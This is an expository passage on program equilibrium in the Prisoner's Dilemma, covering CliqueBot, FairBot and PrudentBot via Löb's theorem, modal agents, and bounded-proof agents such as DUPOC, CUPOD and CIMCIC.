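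The outcome can be unequal. Suppose the agreed text has Row always cooperate and Column cooperate with probability 0.6. Row expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2, and Column expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. If either player changes the text, the other's program defects and the player who changed it gets at most 1. Row therefore accepts the deal for a gain of 0.2. Column cannot defect more often without changing the text, because the probability is part of it. If the text had Column cooperate less than half the time, Row would expect less than 1 and would do better to submit DefectBot. Many deals give both players at least 1, and choosing among them is a separate bargaining problem.

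In a two-player game, no program equilibrium can give a player less than her minmax payoff. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, she has some random mixture of actions that earns at least that much on average whatever her opponent does, and she can submit a program that plays it.

### Commitments that are not programs

Kalai and colleagues show that the same reasoning applies to any device that commits a player to respond to the other player's device, as contracts and hired agents can. In their divorce example, each spouse may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, neither spouse gains by switching, just as with CliqueBot.

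Their devices are also voluntary. A player may pick an action without committing, and the other player's device cannot detect which action she picked. In Tennenholtz's setting, a player cannot hide her choice this way, because her opponent can read even a one-line program that always cooperates.

They also reach payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem leaves out. In this game, the players do best if exactly one of them fights:

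| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Relinquish | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If each player fights independently with probability f, each expects 2f² + 10f(1 − f), which is at most 3.125, when f = 5/8. If a shared fair coin decided which player fights, each would expect 5. Players who randomize independently can't match this, because sometimes both or neither will fight.

Kalai and colleagues let the players generate the coin flip themselves. Each player's device names a lottery and contains a number between 0 and 1, which she picks without seeing the other's. If both devices name the same lottery, they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If the result is below one half, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes. Otherwise, they do the reverse. If either player picks her number at random, every result is equally likely whatever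 the other picks, so the other cannot rig the lottery. If the devices name different lotteries, each player plays an action drawn from the strategy that holds the other to her minmax payoff.

Kalai and colleagues prove a complete folk theorem for two-player games by letting players randomise over which device to submit, whereas Tennenholtz considered only players who pick one program for certain. In both results, the players must still settle on the same text or lottery. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine two parties signing the same contract without talking first, although the talk need not be binding.

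### The designer and the agent she submits

Suppose a designer follows CDT and expects her opponent to submit CliqueBot. Her choice of program affects what the opponent's program does, because that program will read hers. She gets 2 by submitting CliqueBot and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so CDT recommends CliqueBot.

A player doesn't have to be sure that her opponent will submit CliqueBot. If the opponent submits CliqueBot with probability q and DefectBot otherwise, submitting CliqueBot earns 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q, while submitting DefectBot earns 1. CliqueBot can be the wrong choice only if the opponent might submit a program that treats some other source code better than CliqueBot's.

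Now suppose she submits a program that itself follows CDT and picks C or D after reading its opponent's code. If it meets an exact copy, both programs defect, as CDT recommends, and each player gets 1. A CDT designer who foresees this will not submit a program that reasons the way she does. CliqueBot avoids the problem because it doesn't reason about payoffs. Its rule is hard-coded, as Filan remarks in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*.

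EDT and UDT recommend the same choice to this designer as CDT, since her program affects her opponent's action through ordinary causation. The CliqueBot equilibrium therefore doesn't settle whether an agent should cooperate with its copy, because it moves the decision to an earlier point, where the theories agree. The equilibrium also requires that the designer can't overrule her program later. If she could change its action after CliqueBot had read the program, she would defect and get a payoff of 3.

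### Agents that predict each other perfectly

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) provides a test of whether cooperation comes from the players' knowledge of each other, with the text comparison being just a crude way to get that knowledge. The agents in the paper can find out exactly how likely each opponent is to take each action.

Ordinary programs cannot always predict each other. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. If both were deterministic programs that could predict each other, each would have to react to the other's reaction, and no pair of choices would be stable.

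A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program return 1 with probability greater than p?", including questions about programs that consult the same oracle. It must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. Suppose a program asks whether it will return 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, so either answer is allowed and there is no contradiction. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can follow these rules for all such questions at once.

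Their agents follow CDT. To choose between actions 0 and 1, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent describes a program that returns 1 with probability

(expected payoff of action 1 − expected payoff of action 0 + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than one half. It takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. Agents built this way always play a Nash equilibrium of the base game. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time.

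In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if action 1 is defecting and the payoffs are divided by 3, defecting is better by 1/3 whatever the opponent does, so the probability is (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. The oracle answers yes, and both agents defect. Their knowledge of each other does not help them, even if they are identical, because each holds the other's behaviour fixed when comparing its actions.

Howard describes a program that runs on a fast computer, works out what a slower opponent will do against it, and then does the same. The opponent's designer gets 2 if her program cooperates and 1 if it defects, so she has a reason to make it cooperate. The oracle agents also predict their opponents, but they use the prediction to find their own best action, while Howard's program uses it to reward cooperation.

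CliqueBot compares its opponent's source code with its own, without predicting what a different program would do. So cooperation is an equilibrium because each program's action depends on the other's code in such a way that defecting would lower a player's payoff. Prediction is one way to create this dependence, but it isn't sufficient, and exact copies don't need it. The programs do need some access to each other. Duclaux and colleagues show that if the programs get no information about their opponents, the program game reduces to the base game.

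### One extra space

Howard noticed that when programs compare source code as text, a small formatting change can prevent cooperation. Adding a few spaces to his program creates a version that cooperates with its own copies but defects against the original. In his ten-player tournament, if five players used each version, every player would get 13 points instead of the 18 they would get if all ten programs matched. Tennenholtz's general program has the same problem, and a formatting error could have worse consequences there because in some games the punishment also hurts the player who carries it out.

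CliqueBot also fails to cooperate with better-designed cooperators. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) compares it with three programs that search for proofs and one that simulates its opponent. Those four all cooperate with one another if their settings are suitable, but when any of them plays CliqueBot, both programs defect.

Players who can talk beforehand may agree on the exact text of their programs, but this is much harder if they write them at different times or if the programs also have other jobs. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that otherwise different programs could cooperate. This also answers the objection that two identical programs are really one player. The economist Mikio Nakayama later generalised Howard's program to a "kinship-recognizing program", which also cooperates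 with programs similar enough to it. One could also give a program a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone must then work out in advance which texts belong on it.

Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium despite this weakness. The definition requires only that neither player can gain by changing her program, and a player who adds a space to CliqueBot does worse. It therefore does not distinguish a pair of CliqueBots from a more tolerant pair that is also in equilibrium. Oesterheld told Filan that robustness is still an intuitive notion that researchers have not built into a formal solution concept, and that a game theorist who visited his conference poster found this strange.

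It is natural to require that a program respond only to its opponent's behaviour. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call simulation-based programs relatively robust partly because such programs respond identically to opponents that behave the same way. But this requirement is hard to apply to CliqueBot. The versions with and without the extra space behave differently, since each cooperates with a text that the other defects against. A program could therefore meet the requirement and still cooperate with one version while defecting against the other.

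A definition would also have to say how much deviation to tolerate. Oesterheld thinks it is unclear how severely a robust program should punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time instead of always, and he expects the answer to depend on the game.

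## How can two programs each prove that the other will cooperate?

CliqueBot defects against any program whose source code differs from its own, including many that would have cooperated back. A more flexible program could read its opponent's code and cooperate if it can prove that the opponent will. Löb's theorem led agents to take $5 instead of $10 and to stay off a bridge, but it also shows that two of these flexible programs will cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will.

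### Löb's theorem

Take any formal system that includes Peano Arithmetic, and any statement p. The theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is:

If the system proves "□p → p", then it proves p.

The arrow stands for "if … then", so "□p → p" means "if there is a proof of p, then p is true". If the system is sound, this holds for every p, but by Löb's theorem the system can prove it only when it can also prove p itself. If p is "0 = 1", then "□p → p" amounts to "there is no proof that 0 = 1", which means that the system is consistent. Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

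One can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's:

1. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves "□p → p".
2. Add "p is false" as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that Peano Arithmetic has no proof of p.
3. If Peano Arithmetic has no proof of p, then adding "p is false" creates no contradiction. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is inconsistent. "p is false" therefore contradicts Peano Arithmetic, which means that Peano Arithmetic proves p.

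The usual direct proof builds a sentence s that is equivalent to "if s has a proof, then p". Suppose s has a proof. Then "□s → p" has one too. The system can also check the proof of s, which gives a proof of □s, and the two together give a proof of p. So □s implies □p, and by the assumption "□p → p" it also implies p. Since "□s implies p" is equivalent to s, the system has now proved s. It can therefore prove □s, and from that p. Bailitis points out that the argument needs only four general properties of □, regardless of how one encodes proofs as numbers.

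Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has no proof". The logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence h equivalent to "this sentence has a proof" is provable. Löb answered that it is: "□h → h" holds by construction, so Löb's theorem implies that h has a proof. For a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that it will cooperate, the statement "this program cooperates" is equivalent to its own provability, just as h is.

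### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues define FairBot as follows, where X(FairBot) is the action X returns when it reads FairBot's code:

```
FairBot(X):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "X(FairBot) = C":
        return C
    return D
```

As with proof-based UDT, FairBot's search has no limit, so nobody could run the program. Barasz and colleagues instead treat the program as a formula of arithmetic, and count FairBot as cooperating if the formula is true. A version that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length can run on a computer, and it also cooperates with itself if the limit is large enough.

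FairBot cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only if Peano Arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates. Peano Arithmetic is sound, so the opponent cooperates whenever FairBot does. A player facing FairBot therefore gets at most 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation. If two FairBots cooperate with each other, neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

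To see that they do cooperate, take two FairBots that different people wrote. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Peano Arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. □B → A, and □A → B. This follows from reading the two programs, since each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
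3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each part.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So Peano Arithmetic proves both A and B. FairBot 1 finds the proof of B, FairBot 2 finds the proof of A, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who had described a FairBot on LessWrong in 2010.

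Only line 1 depends on the source code, and it would be the same in any programming language, so two FairBots written in different languages would still cooperate. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) points out that Howard's and McAfee's CliqueBots would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC while McAfee gave a formula from the theory of computation.

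The two programs can even use different formal systems, provided that both systems include a common one, such as Peano Arithmetic, which can prove that they include it. One FairBot could add the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is consistent" and the other "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent", and they would still cooperate. But the second FairBot can be exploited, because its added axiom is false. Suppose its opponent cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that 0 = 1, and defects otherwise. This opponent always defects, but the second FairBot can prove in its own system that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates too.

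### Why they don't both defect

Mutual defection looks just as consistent with the two programs as mutual cooperation. If both defect, neither search finds a proof of cooperation, and a FairBot defects exactly when its search fails.

The difference is that FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof and defects when it doesn't. A proof that one FairBot cooperates therefore leads to a proof that the other does, and vice versa. To prove that a FairBot defects, Peano Arithmetic would have to prove that there is *no* proof of cooperation. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a system that proves some statement has no proof also proves its own consistency, which Peano Arithmetic cannot do. Both FairBots would defect only if both searches failed, and the five lines above show that they succeed.

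Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation, depending on which action the designer makes conditional on a proof. Swapping C and D throughout FairBot's code produces a program that defects if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two such programs defect against each other, and the proof is the same five lines with C and D swapped.

Barasz and colleagues see the result as a formal version of Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the idea that players who know they reason alike should cooperate. They do not conclude that rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impractically long computations. The work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *New report* (2015) says Löb's theorem is also of broader interest because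 it is a basic example of an algorithm that treats its own output as part of the world.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates. The proof that CooperateBot cooperates is trivial, so FairBot finds it, cooperates and gets 2. It would have got 3 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that avoids this loss but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. Their PrudentBot makes a second check:

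```
PrudentBot(X):
    if Peano Arithmetic proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
    and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":
        return C
    return D
```

PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PA+2 is PA+1 plus the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

The first search makes PrudentBot unexploitable, as FairBot's search does. The second tests whether the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. CooperateBot would cooperate with such a program, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot.

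The second search needs a stronger system than the first because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that no such proof exists. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove this without proving its own consistency, but PA+1 has that consistency as an axiom. If PrudentBot ran both searches in Peano Arithmetic, it would therefore defect against FairBot and against its own copy. Running both in PA+1 wouldn't let it cooperate with a copy either, because the copy's defection against DefectBot would then depend on the consistency of PA+1.

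When PrudentBot meets FairBot, PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Peano Arithmetic can prove that this proof exists, because the proof can be checked line by line. PrudentBot then cooperates if and only if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates with it, so the argument that makes two FairBots cooperate applies here too, as it does when two PrudentBots meet.

The next table gives the row program's action first, then the column program's. The last column shows the row program's total payoff from playing each of the five programs once.

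| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, D | C, C | C, D | 4 |
| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | 7 |
| CliqueBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | D, D | D, D | 8 |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C | 8 |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | C, C | C, C | 9 |

PrudentBot comes first only because of the games against CooperateBot. Without them, it and FairBot would each score 6. Neither cooperates with CliqueBot, because CliqueBot defects against both.

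### Modal agents and how to compute what they do

FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what certain systems can prove about its opponent's actions. Its behaviour therefore fits in a formula of provability logic, the logic of the box:

- FairBot cooperates ↔ □(the opponent cooperates with FairBot)
- PrudentBot cooperates ↔ □(the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot) and □(Peano Arithmetic is consistent → the opponent defects against DefectBot)

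The double arrow means "if and only if". The last part of PrudentBot's formula expresses the search in PA+1, since PA+1 proves a statement exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves that the statement follows from Peano Arithmetic's consistency.

A modal agent's formula may refer to how the opponent treats the agent itself and a fixed list of simpler modal agents. Every such reference must be inside a box. An agent that refers to no third party, such as FairBot, has rank 0. PrudentBot refers to DefectBot, which has rank 0, so PrudentBot has rank 1. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends the definition to larger games by giving an agent a formula for each action, exactly one of which must hold.

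The rule about boxes makes the outcome of every match definite. Without it, if two programs each copied the other, both cooperating and both defecting would be consistent outcomes. If one copied the other while the other did the opposite, no outcome would be consistent. When every reference is inside a box, the equations have exactly one solution, up to statements that Peano Arithmetic proves equivalent. This follows from the fixed point theorem and a companion theorem on uniqueness. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed point theorem in 1975, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*.

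One can find the solution without searching for proofs by working through a series of levels, starting from level 0. At each level, □p counts as true if p is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □p is true there. Each program takes the action it settles on as the levels increase.

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
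| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

In the second row, FairBot cooperates at level 0 because everything has a proof there. Level 0 corresponds to the imaginary case in which Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. DefectBot defects at level 0, so "there is a proof that DefectBot cooperates" is false from level 1 up, and FairBot defects at all those levels. PA+1 rules out level 0, PA+2 rules out levels 0 and 1, and each further system rules out one more level. So PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2.

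Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that does these calculations. Critch, Dennis and Russell note in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) that the method is fast enough for tournaments among dozens of agents. The program also helped with the research. In the post announcing the preprint, Patrick LaVictoire recalls that he had earlier designed an agent called Masquerade, which did almost everything he wanted but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. The group found PrudentBot only after they had the program. According to Duclaux and colleagues, A. M. Berns formalised modal agents in the proof checker Lean, in a 2026 library called ModalAgents.

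### What an agent can learn without a third party

PrudentBot's reference to DefectBot, or some reference like it, is unavoidable. Barasz and colleagues prove that if Peano Arithmetic proves that a rank-0 agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent also cooperates with CooperateBot.

Suppose Peano Arithmetic proves that agent X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot finds that proof and cooperates with X, and Peano Arithmetic can prove this too. X then has a proof that FairBot cooperates with it, just as it does for CooperateBot. A rank-0 agent has no other information about its opponent, so it must treat FairBot and CooperateBot alike, even though they treat other agents, such as DefectBot, differently.

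The theorem assumes that every program searches for proofs in the same system. A bot discussed in *Yet More Modal Combat* gets around the theorem by cooperating only with opponents that really do cooperate "but not obviously", meaning that some weaker system W can't prove they cooperate. W can prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so the bot defects against it without considering any third program. But a commenter shows that the bot can cooperate only with those FairBots whose own system proves that W is consistent.

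Testing the opponent against DefectBot is also an imperfect way to find out whether it responds to what others do. A program that cooperates with everything except DefectBot's exact text passes both of PrudentBot's checks, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get by defecting.

PrudentBot can also make the opposite mistake and defect against an agent that would reciprocate cooperation. The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* asks whether every unexploitable rank-0 agent that cooperates with itself is FairBot in another form. A commenter shows that this holds for formulas without nested boxes, but gives a counterexample with one box inside another, an agent that cooperates if there is a proof that there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. This agent is as safe as FairBot and would reciprocate PrudentBot's cooperation. But on the ladder it defects against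 DefectBot only from level 2 up, so PA+1 cannot prove that it does. PrudentBot therefore defects, and each gets 1 instead of 2.

If PrudentBot used PA+2 for its second search, it would cooperate with the double-box agent. It would still be unexploitable because its first search would be the same. Barasz and colleagues note that using a system much higher than PA+1 would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it easier to exploit. However high the system, PrudentBot will still fail to cooperate with some cooperative programs.

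### Three obstacles to a best agent

No program does best against every opponent, because for any program X someone can write another that cooperates with everyone except X. Modal agents can't single out X by comparing text, since they respond only to behaviour, so this argument doesn't rule out a best modal agent. Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to any modal agent, including PrudentBot, being the best of its class.

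An agent can lose in one match because of what it rightly does in another. For example, TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot meets this condition and gets 2. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot and TrollBot defect against each other, and PrudentBot gets 1. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, then another modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

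The second obstacle is that an agent may need to treat two opponents differently when it can't tell them apart. JustBot cooperates with X if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two behave identically against everyone. But JustBot's condition doesn't depend on how X treats JustBot, so a program that recognises FairBot's exact text, cooperates with it and defects against everything else gets 2 from FairBot and 3 from JustBot. No modal agent can get both payoffs, because modal agents act the same way towards opponents that behave identically.

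WaitFairBot illustrates the third obstacle, a modal agent's limited view of the ladder. For any number K, WaitFairBot(K) cooperates with X if PA+K is consistent and proves that X cooperates with WaitFairBot(K). PA+K is in fact consistent, but the consistency condition fails at every level of the ladder up to K. WaitFairBot(K) therefore looks exactly like DefectBot up to level K and can start cooperating only above it.

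A modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defecting by some level n. If K is larger than n, the agent already defects at level K, where WaitFairBot(K) still looks like DefectBot. WaitFairBot(K) then has no proof that the agent cooperates, so it defects too. FairBot itself defects against WaitFairBot(K) for every K. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) does cooperate with WaitFairBot(K), but not with versions of WaitFairBot that use a larger number than K.

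A commenter on the preprint worried that this amounts to defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter than oneself. The reply was that a powerful agent can still make itself easy to predict. For example, it might search through stronger and stronger systems but act as soon as it finds a proof at a low level. FairBot and PrudentBot can both cooperate with such an agent, since they need to follow only the first steps of its search. Cooperating with every unpredictable opponent instead would be worse, because it would reward programs for hiding that they defect.

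Barasz and colleagues leave open whether another useful definition of "best" avoids the three obstacles. They suggest that PrudentBot is good enough against the modal agents one would expect to meet, since someone trying to win is unlikely to submit TrollBot or JustBot. This argument assumes something about which opponents exist. Most games require such an assumption, because the best choice usually depends on what the other players do, even in games without source code.

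### Should a program exploit CooperateBot?

The preference for PrudentBot over FairBot depends on the view that it is right to defect against CooperateBot. Some readers see FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a virtue because it rewards a trusting partner.

Barasz and colleagues answer with a deliberately silly example in which a person with a cold is deciding whether to go out, which would spread the virus to her friends. There is a very small chance that the virus will mutate and put her in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing a large outbreak. With suitable payoffs, she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, but nobody thinks she should infect her friends to repay it. Things in the world don't come labelled as agents or non-agents, and almost anything that fails to harm someone could count as a CooperateBot. LaVictoire similarly says that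 an agent shouldn't make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

They allow for two exceptions. If the virus could predict its host's behaviour and respond to it, negotiating with it might make sense, but it would no longer be a CooperateBot. And if the person cared about the virus as much as about her friends, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second exception answers the complaint that exploiting CooperateBot is unkind. A designer who minds hurting it should count that in the payoffs, so defecting would no longer be worth 3 to her.

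This argument is convincing for a single match, but it is weaker if other programs respond to how one treats CooperateBot. Such programs are not far-fetched, since a commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* assumed from JustBot's name that it tests how its opponent treats CooperateBot. Suppose a program cooperates with X if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot gets 2 against it and PrudentBot gets 1. This cancels the extra point PrudentBot gets by defecting against CooperateBot, so the two do equally well if they meet this program and CooperateBot equally often.

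Critch, Dennis and Russell point out that running the extra proof search may also reduce an agent's payoff. If a tenth of opponents are CooperateBots and the rest treat FairBot and PrudentBot alike, the extra search gains an average of 0.1 per game, so it is worth running only if the penalty for running it is smaller than that.

CooperateBots may not last, either. In a population where successful programs spread, PrudentBot scores 3 against each CooperateBot, which scores 0, so CooperateBots die out and PrudentBot loses its advantage over FairBot. FairBots let CooperateBots survive. In most of the populations that Duclaux and colleagues simulated, which did not include PrudentBot, a FairBot with limited proofs ended up coexisting with CooperateBot. This carries a risk, because a DefectBot that enters a population of just these two scores 3 against each CooperateBot and 1 against each FairBot,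 and so averages more than the residents' 2 whenever FairBots make up less than half of the population.

So the case for PrudentBot is strongest where the number of CooperateBots doesn't depend on how well they do, as with viruses and rocks. When people submit programs to win, a designer who expects to meet PrudentBot has no reason to submit CooperateBot, so the choice between FairBot and PrudentBot matters much less.

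## Does proof-based cooperation survive limits on computation?

No computer could run FairBot's unlimited search. DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot that always stops. It tries every proof of at most k characters, cooperates if one of them proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. The argument that two FairBots cooperate doesn't carry over directly, because DUPOC(k) can't find a proof longer than k characters.

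### Why a limit seems to block cooperation

When DUPOC(k) meets its copy, it returns C only if it first finds a proof, in at most k characters, that it returns C. A proof that followed the program step by step would never end, because it would have to show that DUPOC(k) finds a proof that it returns C, which would require showing the same thing again. If this were the only way to build the proof, the search would run out and both programs would defect.

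Andrew Critch put the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members across several talks. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect, according to *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*.

The guess is right for small k. No proof about a program fits into ten characters, so DUPOC(10) defects against everything, even CooperateBot. The guess is wrong for large k, because a proof exists that avoids the endless chain.

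### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose the system proves this for every k above some number:

If p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.

Then there is a threshold such that the system proves p(k) for every k above it.

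The formal system has to meet four conditions:

- It can describe every computable function.
- It can write the number k in roughly log k characters, as ordinary digits do.
- It allows abbreviations inside proofs.
- If a proof has n characters, the system can verify it in another proof of at most e × n characters, where e is a constant.

To apply the theorem to DUPOC, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The system can prove this implication from the program's code. So DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy for all k above some threshold.

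The proof fits within the limit because a single argument of fixed length covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. A trillion has only 13 digits, so a limit of a trillion characters leaves plenty of room.

The theorem's proof resembles the usual proof of Löb's theorem, but its self-referring sentence s is equivalent to "if s has a *short* proof, then p". A short proof of s, together with a check of that proof, gives a longer proof of p. The length of the check matters because this longer proof must still fit within f(k).

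Instead of assuming the fourth condition, Duclaux and colleagues fixed a particular system and proved a weaker bound, under which the work of checking grows at most as a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs whose length is some power of log k. But the bound gives little idea of how large k must be. Even (log₂ k)¹⁶ is larger than k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². The real threshold could be far lower, and nobody has calculated it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists the size of the threshold as an open problem. He suggests starting with two simple agents in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate.

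The result also holds for programs that make random choices. Critch, Dennis and Russell describe a version that searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. For large k, two of these programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. If q is 0.9, these values are 0.8 and 0.81.

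### The kinder program does worse

CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects. If the proof system is sound, CUPOD therefore never defects against a cooperator, whereas DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. One would expect CUPOD to cooperate with a copy of itself more easily than DUPOC does.

The bounded theorem also applies when p(k) is "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy". CUPOD(k) defects if there is a proof of this within k characters, so for large k such a proof exists and both copies defect. As with the unlimited versions, the agents take the action that depends on finding a proof.

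Extra computing power therefore lowers the payoffs of two CUPODs. Two copies of CUPOD(10) can't prove anything, so they cooperate and get 2 each. With a large enough limit, they get 1 each. For two DUPOCs, a large enough limit raises the payoffs from 1 each to 2 each.

Critch, Dennis and Russell apply this to institutions. Two organisations may cooperate only because they understand each other too poorly to predict betrayal. If they then open their records to each other, an expectation of defection could become self-fulfilling. They advise organisations to consider adopting DUPOC-like policies before revealing their inner workings. Their advice rests on an analogy, since the theorem requires reasoners that can represent their own reasoning and the resources it uses.

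### When one's own cooperation implies the other's

DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CIMCIC(k), short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", needs only a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent does too. CIMCIC is still unexploitable because it cooperates only after proving this implication, and a sound system proves only true implications, so whenever CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent does too.

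Two exact copies of CIMCIC cooperate, because "I cooperate" and "my opponent cooperates" are the same statement about the same program. The implication each program is looking for is "if p, then p", which has a trivial proof. If the two programs are written differently, proving that they cooperate requires the bounded theorem. Adding a few characters to a proof that both cooperate gives a proof of the implication each program is looking for. Setting f(k) to half of k leaves room for those characters, and the theorem then shows that both cooperate. The same argument works for CIMCIC against DUPOC.

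EDT and UDT recommend cooperating with an exact copy for a similar reason, but they also compare the payoff with what the agent would get by defecting, which CIMCIC does not do. Against CooperateBot, CIMCIC proves that its opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 2, whereas EDT and UDT recommend defecting, which gets 3. CIMCIC also needs a proof, while EDT can recommend cooperating when the opponent is only likely to make the same choice.

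CIMCIC tries to prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", which is also true whenever CIMCIC defects, because the "if" part is then false. CIMCIC defects against DefectBot, so the implication is true in that case. But CIMCIC cannot prove it, because a proof would make CIMCIC cooperate, and the implication would then be false. Proof-based UDT has the same protection against spurious proofs of a high payoff.

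### When DUPOC meets CUPOD

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues proved that for every k, DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates when the two meet, so DUPOC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0.

Critch, Dennis and Russell had conjectured this outcome for large k, but they thought the obvious argument for it failed. That argument is that CUPOD is DUPOC with C and D exchanged, so the two should take opposite actions, and DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. Their objection was that exchanging the letters in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. For example, if the system represents C as 0 and D as 1, a proof that one program returns 0 might be slightly shorter than the corresponding proof that the other returns 1. For some k, only the shorter proof would fit within the limit.

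Duclaux and colleagues remove this asymmetry through their choice of proof system. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. They include the axiom in both orders, so that swapping the symbols turns one version into the other. They measure a proof's length by its number of symbols, counting every symbol equally.

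Programs need more care, because a statement about a program normally refers to it by its code number, which doesn't change when the action symbols are exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each program's name from a number that it shares with its mirror image and the two action symbols in a particular order. Exchanging the symbols turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's. The argument then goes as follows:

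1. Exchanging C and D throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. DUPOC(k) looks for a proof that CUPOD(k) cooperates with it. Exchanging C and D turns this statement into "DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k)", which is what CUPOD(k) is trying to prove. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. The system is sound, so this is impossible.
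4. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action.
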